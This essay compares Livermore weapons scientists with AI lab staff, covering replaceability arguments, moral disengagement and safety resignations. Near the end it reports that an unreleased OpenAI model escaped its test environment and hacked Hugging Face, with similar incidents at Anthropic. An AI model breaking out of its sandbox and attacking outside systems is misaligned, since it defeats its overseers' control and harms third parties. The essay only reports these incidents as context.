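Secrecy also affected how recruits saw themselves and behaved. Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that Gusterson treats the security clearance as a rite of passage. It signalled to recruits that they belonged to a select group, but it also made them watch their behaviour and avoid, for instance, meetings of peace activists. One wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

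Secrecy also made it harder to leave, because scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* quotes a scientist from the writer Debra Rosenthal's interviews at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories in New Mexico: "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A Livermore designer who left risked his career, not his life, but he still had more to lose each year he stayed.

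### The ethic of deterrence

The scientists believed their work was moral because nuclear weapons kept the peace and would never be used. Some considered them more ethical than napalm or land mines, which kill people routinely. One man who had protested against the Vietnam War finished his doctorate when physics jobs were scarce. He told Gusterson that he chose nuclear over conventional weapons work because it would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Most of the scientists also trusted Western governments with nuclear weapons and thought it would be wrong to build them for countries such as Iran.

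Critics have called the scientists' belief that the weapons will never be used self-deception, and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton sees it as a form of denial. But many people who never worked at a weapons laboratory also believe in deterrence, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The scientists may be wrong about the future, but their argument is more than a product of laboratory life. They probably learned at Livermore how to live comfortably with that argument.

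Gusterson asked each researcher whether he had thought about the ethics of the work. Many told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because their colleagues did not think about it in the same way. They cannot all have been right. Gusterson concluded that individuals did think about the question, but the laboratory gave them nowhere to discuss it together.

Other observers thought there was less reflection. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, said that most employees took the job because they needed work and had never given its morality much thought. Rosenthal found that scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia never talked about the morality of their work. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, reproduces both remarks from Gusterson's book. Both are compatible with Gusterson's conclusion, because King and Rosenthal would have missed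 doubts that people kept to themselves. But people who tell a visiting anthropologist that they struggled with their conscience may be trying to make a good impression.

Loeb's main objection was that Gusterson declined to judge. Loeb accepted that sympathy for the designers had helped Gusterson understand them, but thought he hid behind theories in which there are only competing versions of the truth. This is a fair moral complaint, but it weakens the book less as evidence, since Gusterson can describe how people come to accept deterrence without deciding whether they are right. Gusterson also printed fourteen pages of comments by nine of his subjects, who included activists and church leaders as well as laboratory staff.

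Living there affected him too. He had bad dreams about nuclear war when he arrived, but they stopped, and he told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. Nobody was paying him to design weapons, so being around people who found them normal may have been enough to change how he felt. But the Cold War ended during the same years, which must have eased the fears of many people who had never been to Livermore.

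Live tests and rivalry with the Soviet Union were part of the laboratories' culture, but the laboratories evidently did not need either to recruit people. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. One scientist put a sign on his door saying "Will work for food." Yet the laboratories later had roughly as many weapons scientists as before, according to Gusterson, and were training a new generation. The government did, however, make up for the lost tests with very expensive lasers and computers.

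### AI companies

Compartmentalization explains little about AI companies because staff generally know what they are building, though an engineer may not know what another team has found, and a company could restrict its safety test results to a few people. The more likely parallels are with Livermore, in who joins and what colleagues talk about.

An OpenAI employee has written that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company. He added that those who do join often find the job stressful and leave, usually because they feel sidelined or unhappy. He knew of only one person who had arguably lost his job for acting on such beliefs, and he considered that case complicated. If he is right, the company can end up with few worried employees without rejecting any applicant for being worried. But managers can also drive worried employees out without a policy, for example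 by giving a project so few resources that its staff give up.

A hypothetical field of 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 of whom are worried about extinction, illustrates how strong this effect could be. If 20 percent of the worried researchers and 60 percent of the others would accept a job at a company, and it hires everyone willing, it gets 60 worried people and 420 others. Only 12.5 percent of its staff are then worried, compared with 30 percent of the field. If a quarter of the worried staff and a tenth of the others leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the share falls to about 8 percent after three years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Calm among the staff is therefore weak evidence that the work is safe, even if they know more about it than anyone else.

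Anthropic began with the opposite kind of selection, hiring mainly from the AI safety community. It has since grown from seven founders to its present size, doubling its staff about every seven months on average. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that, in their view, it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

The same OpenAI employee said that his company had roughly doubled in size every year since he arrived. At that rate, no more than one in eight employees has been there for over three years. He said new staff from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' habits with them, and he thought it takes constant effort to keep a shared culture in a company of more than ten people. A company growing this fast has no time for anything like the long apprenticeship at Livermore. Its staff may still be as silent as Livermore's,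 because people who have just met rarely start by discussing their views on extinction.

He did not think the subject was taboo. In his view, most employees everywhere treat their job as a job. They care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant, and they do not settle deep philosophical disagreements at work. This resembles King's description of Livermore, and it comes from someone who still works at the company and has less reason to criticise it.

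People in the industry also call those who expect a catastrophe "doomers", usually as a put-down. An ambitious researcher might keep quiet about a serious worry to avoid the label. This is plausible, but there is no good measurement of how often it happens, and the label probably matters less at Anthropic, given the company's own warnings.

Staff who discuss the danger openly can still get used to it. The argument for staying ahead can reassure Anthropic's employees much as deterrence reassured the designers at Livermore. But an AI company sells what it builds, so its staff cannot reassure themselves that their work will never be used.

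A company could use an anonymous survey to find out whether its employees resemble the scientists who each thought they were the only one with a conscience. It would ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is and how they expect their colleagues to answer. If 40 percent gave a high figure but most guessed that only 10 percent of their colleagues would, employees would be keeping quiet about a disagreement with the company's course that many of them share. If the guesses were accurate, the staff would have chosen to carry on knowing what their colleagues thought.

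## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

An employee who worries about the danger can still stay because he thinks the company would hire somebody else if he left. This is the replaceability argument, and politicians use it as well as scientists. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, who said in 2002 that if the country closed its defence industry, someone else would supply "the arms that we supply." When Geoffrey Hinton left Google, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work.

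The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours helped to spread the argument among people who want their jobs to do good. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. In a similar example from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* applies the same reasoning to harmful industries, where it makes the harm of taking a job look much smaller.

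If a researcher refuses to join a dangerous program, the program loses only the part of his output that it couldn't get from someone else. His refusal removes 10% of that output if the program would get 90% of it anyway, and 60% if it would get 40%. Refusing makes no difference to output only if the program would get all of it anyway, and few people who argue that someone else will do the work give any figure for how much would be replaced.

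The replacement may also be more or less careful than the researcher. Let k be the ratio of the replacement's harm per unit of output to the researcher's. Refusal then reduces the harm by a fraction 1 − r × k.

| Share replaced (r) | Replacement half as harmful (k = 0.5) | Equally harmful (k = 1) | Twice as harmful (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% less harm | 10% less harm | 80% more harm |
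| 0.4 | 80% less harm | 60% less harm | 20% less harm |

Refusing to join increases expected harm if the replacement would be more than 1/r times as harmful, where r is the chance that someone fills the position. At r = 0.9, the replacement needs to be only about 11 percent more harmful, but at r = 0.4, the replacement has to be two and a half times as harmful. So the argument "better me than someone careless" works best for people who are easy to replace. These are often junior staff, who make few decisions and whose care makes little difference.

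### What sets r

Researchers with rare skills are harder to replace, and their pay roughly indicates how rare those skills are. A company that could get the same work from the next applicant has no reason to pay one researcher millions of dollars extra. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI industry, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that labs make enormous offers because so few people can do the work. If so, a researcher with one of those offers can hardly claim to be replaceable, though an engineer whose job attracts hundreds of qualified applicants has a better case.

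Hiring also takes time. If a company needs six months to find an equally good replacement, it loses a tenth of the work over a five-year job, so r is 0.9. But if the decisive work will happen within a year, it loses half of that work, and r is 0.5. A vacancy of a few months therefore matters more to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon.

Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, where taking a job does not keep anyone else from getting one. If someone turns down such a firm, it does not hire someone else instead, so r is close to zero. A company growing as fast as Anthropic may be more like these firms than like a laboratory with a fixed number of posts. However, researchers at an AI company share a limited supply of computing power, so if one person does not join,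 the others can run more experiments.

Filling a post can also create a vacancy elsewhere. If OpenAI hires a replacement from Google, OpenAI loses little, but Google loses a researcher. So r might be 0.9 for OpenAI and much lower for the industry. Someone who worries about the technology, whoever builds it, should use the industry figure.

Finally, r depends on what other people do. Suppose a company has ten posts and twelve qualified people willing to take them. The company can still fill every post after two refusals, but each further refusal leaves one empty. A researcher who is sure that nobody else will refuse can set r at 1. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that at least two of the others will refuse, her expected r is 0.7. All twelve may truthfully call themselves replaceable, but the company could not fill any of the posts if they all refused.

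A critic of MacAskill writes on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog that the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they caused. MacAskill could still be right that a single banker who stayed out would have prevented very little of that harm, because the critic's claim is about the whole industry and MacAskill's is about one person's choice.

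80,000 Hours recommends estimating r by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. It adds that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and complains that people misuse its argument to ignore the direct harm of a job.

### Glover on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that this reasoning would excuse almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people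 refuse to take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks that anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does, will find it hard to answer.

Glover separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. For the first, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them go hungry again. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College summary for students, explains that each bandit's share is still one lunch. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's fraction of the harm rather than round it down to zero.

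A candidate either wins or loses an election, so an extra vote for somebody who is already sure to win has no effect on the result. A weapons program can work the same way. If it needs only ten chemists and has twelve, one refusal may change nothing. But a chemist's contribution can also be a matter of degree, since an additional chemist may make a nerve gas slightly deadlier.

When a possible harm is very large, even a tiny share of it matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI program has a 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people, and that one researcher contributes one part in 10,000 of that risk. At r = 0.9, with an equally careful replacement, refusing removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, or 8,000 expected deaths. This assumes that the risk rises smoothly with the amount of work, and nobody knows whether it does. By the same calculation, a researcher who joins and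 lowers the risk by one part in 100,000 prevents 8,000 expected deaths.

Glover rejects a common reply to the claim that an act makes no difference, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs when refusing would achieve nothing, and the answer is the same as for one person. Ignoring what others will do can lead to worse results. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country did so may be destroyed if no other country disarms.

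Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the person who gets it instead might not have done anything useful elsewhere. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, and it leaves him free to criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts he can confine the dishonesty to one part of his life. Even so, a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do less harm by accepting.

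### Integrity and example

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, thought that calculations like these left out a person's own moral commitments. In his example, which MacAskill retells, a man called George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he refuses, someone else will do the work with far greater zeal. In the terms used above, r is close to 1 and k is well above 1, so George would reduce the harm by accepting. Williams argued that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest moral commitments.

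Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He admires people who live by it, but thinks it gives too much weight to avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing when others are likely to suffer as a result. He also thinks it relies on the doubtful idea that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm. Estimating r can't settle this dispute, because someone who agrees with Williams that it matters who does the harm can accept that r is 0.99 and still refuse.

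A refusal can also have an effect through the example it sets for others. Glover describes spirals, in which each person who joins or abandons a practice makes the next more likely to do the same. Suppose a researcher resigns and the company replaces nine tenths of her output, but her example gives each of 20 colleagues who would otherwise have stayed a 2 percent chance of leaving. On average, that leads to 0.4 additional resignations. If the company replaces nine tenths of their output too, the total effect rises from 0.10 to 0.14 of one person's work.

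Joining a program can influence colleagues, just as refusing or leaving can. When a well-known critic of a program joins it, colleagues may conclude that it is safer or more respectable than they had thought. Both effects depend on people knowing what someone did and why. Security officers forbade Joseph Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, so his departure set much less of an example than it could have.

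### Joining to make the program safer

One reason for joining in the table above is to take the place of someone more careless. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Schindler also meant to sabotage the factories' output, whereas a safety researcher at an AI lab usually wants the company's product to work.

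*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is probably the most detailed account by a researcher who made this choice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he announced he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave.

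Carlsmith thought this work might be the best way for him to help the world get through the arrival of advanced AI, and he considered himself especially suited to it. After writing about AI from a distance, he wanted to see how a frontier lab operates, and he expected to learn a lot even if he did not stay. He also thought the content of the document mattered, because a model could cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions.

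He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that none had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the benefits did not justify the risk, and that the only viable reason to build superintelligence now was that somebody else might build it anyway. The replaceability argument is therefore central to his view of the company, although he justifies his own job mainly by what he could contribute.

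Carlsmith accepted that several objections had force.

- **The work may not reach the main danger.** Most of the risk may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do not fix that.
- **The company may do more harm than good.** He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but was less sure than he would like. He added that a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.
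- **Safety researchers are too concentrated at Anthropic.** He agreed that this was a real problem and that he was making it worse.
- **A salary and shares can bias judgement.** He planned to live in such a way that he could afford to leave, and could afford for Anthropic's shares to lose value.
- **His move might make people trust the company too much.** He wrote the essay partly to limit that effect by saying where he disagreed with Anthropic.

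He said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, and that he would treat being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted to do as a strong reason to leave. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He thought Anthropic might at some point be in a position where it should drop out of the race on its own, but he did not describe how to recognize that point, and one reader of the essay asked him how.

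### The case against joining

Critics can reply that if somebody else would do a capability researcher's harmful work, somebody else would probably do a safety researcher's useful work too. A person who says "they would have hired another engineer anyway" about the harm and "I can make a difference" about the good is using two values of r. Sometimes this is fair. Carlsmith, for example, could say that few people had studied his subject for as long. But that defense depends on how unusual he is, and most applicants for safety jobs are less unusual.

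Sun points out that safety work also serves the labs' commercial interests, because unaligned models, which don't do what their makers intend, are very hard to sell. A company would have to do some of this work anyway, and each improvement may help it raise money and release the next model sooner. The net benefit is the safety work that the company would not otherwise have paid for, minus any speed-up it causes.

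People who join a lab also leave other jobs. Sun has watched independent writers and policy researchers move to the labs, and she thinks people on a lab's payroll can't do credible journalism or policy advocacy. A lab may easily find another safety researcher, while a small independent organisation can't replace the critic it lost. In that case, the move slightly improves the lab but greatly weakens the people who might have restrained it.

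The critics' hardest question is why the same reasoning seems convincing at so many labs. Employees at rival companies can each believe that their own company will use its power better than its replacement would. They can't all be right, and those who are wrong have friends, pay and status that depend on their continuing to believe it. MacAskill uses the word "corruption" for a related danger, that people who enter a lucrative profession for altruistic reasons will gradually adopt their colleagues' values. Carlsmith saw this risk and intended to keep talking to people with other views. But he would not promise that his opinions would never move toward those of Anthropic's staff, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

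But if every worried researcher followed the critics' advice, the labs would be left to people who do not worry. Outsiders usually can't see a dangerous test result before the company publishes it, and an employee can report wrongdoing only after joining. Carlsmith also argued that labs are well placed to support restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary recruits, who will have little influence and whom the lab can replace. They are less convincing about people with rare knowledge and the authority to use it.

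### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

Unlike most lab researchers, Carlsmith explained himself in public and had thought about the question for years. Sun tried to find out what the others thought by interviewing researchers from frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, about their broad views on AI.

She asked them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone, whatever their politics or views about AI, said they had no idea. She opens her April 2026 New York Times essay, which New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026) excerpts, by saying that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed". She also told 80,000 Hours that it was not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at something like 10 percent.

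When Jasmine Sun asked people building AI why they built it anyway, she heard a range of answers. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) groups the motives under three headings and adds a less common view.

- **Belief in a much better future.** Many researchers expect AI to cure diseases and make goods so cheap that people need not work, and they think this justifies the risk. Sun thought this was probably the most common answer.
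- **Technological determinism.** Many think somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, so they may as well be there to make it go better.
- **A financial stake.** Some want shares in the industry so that they and their families will not be stuck in a "permanent underclass" once AI does most paid work.
- **Preference for AI successors.** A few influential people don't mind whether humans stay in charge, or would rather they did not.

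Only the determinists rely on the replaceability argument. A researcher who believes AI will end disease would want to build it even if nobody else could. Sun sums up the determinist answer as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." She says it often comes with the thought that "I might as well get my bag", slang for making money. A researcher who thinks his work makes no difference to the outcome has one less reason to refuse the money.

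Sun's interviews can't show how common each motive is, but they are useful because people may admit things off the record that they would never publish. In the 80,000 Hours conversation, she didn't say how many interviews she had done, and she described the researchers as a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers. In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026), she writes that her essay drew on more than 50 interviews, but these included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. She lives among the people she describes, and nobody can check her quotations. She says that talk of a permanent underclass is partly an edgy joke, though she knows young workers who chose a lab job because of it.

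A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to take jobs at AI labs. This suggests that many talented people are moving to the labs, but any of the four motives could explain it, as could simple interest in the work.

### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura described eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, in which people switch off their moral standards while doing harm. Seven of them have clear parallels in remarks by scientists and people in AI.

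| Mechanism | What the person does | A remark that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good end | Luis Alvarez, a physicist who watched the Hiroshima bombing from another plane, wrote to his son that his regrets were "tempered with the hope" that the bomb would prevent further wars |
| Euphemistic labelling | Uses a harmless name | Livermore designers called a bomb a "device" |
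| Advantageous comparison | Points to something as bad or worse | James Conant, who worked on poison gas in the First World War, wrote that it had seemed "no more immoral than the manufacture of explosives and guns" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Leaves the decision to others | Edward Teller told Leo Szilard in July 1945 that inventing the bomb "should not give us the responsibility of having a voice" in its use |
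| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over many people | Hinton: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" |
| Disregard of consequences | Looks only at the immediate task | Stanislaw Ulam did not think it immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena" |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than human | An unnamed man at an AI workshop asked Sun, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning people |

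The eighth mechanism is blaming the victims. President Truman came close to it after Hiroshima, when he reminded the public that Japan had started the war at Pearl Harbor. Blaming the victims is hard to apply to AI, because a researcher whose work might kill everyone has no particular victims to accuse.

A remark can fit one of these patterns and still be a good argument. Conant asked a fair question about why chemical weapons should be worse than shells. Teller could argue that elected leaders should decide how to use a weapon, and many people who have never worked on weapons would agree with him. The man at the workshop may sincerely believe that AI systems could deserve more concern than people, alarming as that is. Hinton is unusual in calling his own reasoning an excuse. Bandura's list is therefore useful mainly for noticing reasons that deserve a second look.

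### Telling a reason from a rationalization

Someone who uses a reason for staying as a rationalization will usually find another reason when the first stops being true. One test is whether the person has named a condition for leaving that he or somebody else could recognise when it is met.

"I will stay as long as I do more good than harm" hardly counts as a condition for leaving, because the person can always adjust the estimate. Carlsmith's condition about public writing is much better, since he can compare what he publishes with what he hoped to publish. Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, describes him as working on Claude's constitution and writing independently, so this condition apparently hasn't been met. But a biography can't show which essays he decided not to write. His other condition, concluding that the move was a mistake, depends entirely on his own judgement,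 which working at Anthropic might change.

A researcher who stays because he thinks someone would replace him can also set a condition for leaving. He might decide to leave if the company could not fill his post within six months, or if enough colleagues resigned that it ran short of people with his skills. If he has never asked what his employer would do without him, he is relying on a guess about how easily he could be replaced.

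A stronger test is whether the person left when the reason no longer applied. Suppose half of the people who give a reason depend on it and the other half use it as a rationalization. Suppose also that when the reason disappears, 80 percent of the first group leave and 10 percent of the second do. Then about 89 percent of the people who leave had depended on the reason, compared with about 18 percent of those who stay. In this example, staying is strong evidence that a person didn't depend on the reason, though it would be weaker evidence if leaving were dangerous, as it was at Biopreparat.

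Rotblat left when his reason for joining was gone. Some of the colleagues who stayed had a new reason, to end the war with Japan. A new reason can be honest, and one way to check it is to ask whether it would have persuaded the person to join in the first place. If a physicist would have volunteered in 1942 to build a bomb for use against Japan, then ending that war was a good reason to continue in 1945. Otherwise, the physicist was probably staying for some other reason, such as the wish to finish the job.

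The person can also check whether he accepts the same argument from people he disagrees with. An Anthropic researcher who says that someone else would do his job should be equally willing to excuse a researcher at OpenAI or a Chinese lab. If he thinks that researcher should resign, he needs to explain why his own case is different. If his reason is that his company is more careful, he can check that against its record.

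These checks are easier to apply with a written record. MacAskill suggests that people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away should announce their plan publicly, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. A lab researcher could do something similar by giving a friend outside the industry a dated list of his reasons for joining and the conditions under which he would leave. If he is still there after a condition has been met, the friend can ask him why.

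## Scientists who refused or resigned

Hardly any scientists who refused to join a dangerous program, or left one, wrote down in advance what would make them do so. The evidence for their reasons has to come from letters, interviews and what they did next. Colleagues who stayed are just as informative, because they usually had the same facts and often the same fears.

### Four refusals before AI

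The Austrian physicist Lise Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, fled Germany for Sweden in 1938. That winter she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting in two and calculated how much energy this released. In 1943 she had the chance to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. She refused, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" (Ruth Lewin Sime, *Lise Meitner: A Life in Physics*, 1996).

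Joining the bomb project at Los Alamos would have made Lise Meitner's working life much better. In Stockholm she had a room in an institute whose director didn't want her, with little equipment and no staff of her own. At Los Alamos she would have worked with the best people in her field. Her refusal had no visible effect on the bomb, and American newspapers still linked her name to it in 1945.

Frisch had training similar to Meitner's, had also gone into exile, and had shared in the same discovery, but he went to Los Alamos. By then he had been involved for three years. In 1940, in Britain, he and Rudolf Peierls had written the memorandum that helped convince the government a bomb was practical. Meitner was in a neutral country and had never worked on a bomb, so she had no unfinished work to abandon.

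Franco Rasetti and Enrico Fermi were close collaborators in Rome, and both left Fascist Italy. Fermi went to New York, and Rasetti went to Laval University in Quebec, where he set up a physics department. Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. The following year, the scientists running the British and Canadian atomic project in Montreal invited Rasetti to join, but he declined. He later wrote that no good could come of such monstrous means of destruction, and that he had made few decisions he regretted less.

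Rasetti kept his post at Laval and moved to Johns Hopkins University in 1947, so refusing did his career little harm. But in 1946 he told a friend, the physicist Enrico Persico, that the latest applications of physics disgusted him so much that he was thinking of working only on geology and biology. He became an authority on trilobites, which are extinct sea animals, and later wrote about Alpine flowers. The Montreal project went on without him. He made no public protest at the time, so probably few other physicists followed his example.

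During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and wrote a report on predicting the path of a moving target. In late 1946 a Boeing researcher working on guided missiles asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic printed his letter in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that the only practical use of such missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he no longer thought that supplying scientific information was necessarily innocent.

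Wiener accepted that Boeing could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, and called his refusal a protest "pro forma". He was right, since the report came out as a book in 1949. He made a more serious commitment when he promised not to publish future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Tenure protected his job, but the promise meant giving up military money when the military was paying for much of the research at MIT. His letter reached a large audience, but missile research continued to grow.

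David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, had no general objection to weapons work and had advised the US Navy for years. In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) offered him $1,000 a day to sit on a panel about the computing that President Reagan's missile shield would need. He resigned about two months later and sent the organisers eight short papers explaining why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

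He made the technical argument that large programs become trustworthy only after long use has exposed their errors. The shield's programmers would not know in advance what an attack would look like, could not test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and would have no time to correct it during a battle lasting minutes. Supporters of the shield pointed to the telephone network as a huge system that worked reliably. Critics answered that the network had been in daily use for decades and was not under attack.

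Parnas gave up the fee but kept his professorship, and his papers had some effect. The rest of the panel reported that the software was feasible only if the shield consisted of loosely connected parts, and they criticised contractors for leaving software until last. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Parnas had probably strengthened an argument that other critics could use, but SDI lasted until 1993.

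Anyone with enough knowledge of software could check Parnas's reasoning without trusting him or seeing a secret document. Wiener's letter contained no calculation to check, so a reader who trusted the American government with missiles could simply disagree. Parnas also made it harder for colleagues to stay silent. In his 1987 essay *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, he complained that some of them doubted the missile shield would work but thought they might as well make good use of the money.

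### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the governance of advanced AI. He hoped the company would become more careful as its models became more powerful, and he left in April 2024 after concluding that it would not. OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

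Kokotajlo kept his shares. Vox published the terms in May, and OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their vested equity. His departure did not noticeably slow the company's research, but his refusal to sign helped change a rule that affected all former employees. He was also free to criticise the company, and in 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could escape human control.

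Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 attracted more attention at the time. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. Leike wrote in a post that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post got about 6 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

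Leike knew from the inside how his team had fared, which was directly relevant to OpenAI's promise. The public learned something, but OpenAI then broke up the team and lost its main group working on the problem. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to do similar work, so he gave up little and stayed in the industry. His case is evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, but not that he thought nobody should build such systems.

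### February 2026

Less than two years later, in mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety measures at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. Their reasons differed, although people often count such departures together as safety resignations.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and left to study poetry. He named AI as one of several connected crises and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not identify any decision by Anthropic that he wanted reversed. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, made a more specific complaint in a New York Times essay. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and feared that OpenAI would exploit what users had confided.

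Hitzig's readers could judge whether she was right by watching what OpenAI did with its advertising, but Sharma's readers had much less evidence to judge by. His post got about a million views, according to paddo, and there is no sign that it changed the company's plans.

### Jacob Coxon

As a schoolboy, Coxon read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how an AI system could escape human control, but it did not put him off working on AI. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, he was won over by GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 as he was graduating from Cambridge. It suggested that models would become more capable simply by training on more data.

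He first tried trading energy commodities, then joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for newcomers to the field. He worked directly on capabilities, in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He noticed when members of the safety team began leaving, but was not alarmed at first because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow the technology if they had to.

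Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August a report from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, showed that the Hugging Face episode was worse than people had thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety research, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

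An Anthropic researcher resigned on September 8. In posts on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI systems that improve themselves. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. This fear of a careless rival is the main reason people give for working at Anthropic, and it was part of his reason for leaving.

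The most useful evidence about his motives comes from the interview he gave the next day to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had not given up his entire financial stake in the industry. If his warning hurt AI companies in general, it would hurt those shares too, so it is hard to see a financial motive for it.

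He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The admission was awkward, since he had just accused the company of acting irresponsibly, but it makes him more believable. He was predicting that a company under pressure to race would eventually "have to cut corners", not reporting a case where Anthropic had done so. His charge of irresponsibility makes sense only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company does so, and Anthropic's defenders deny that it is.

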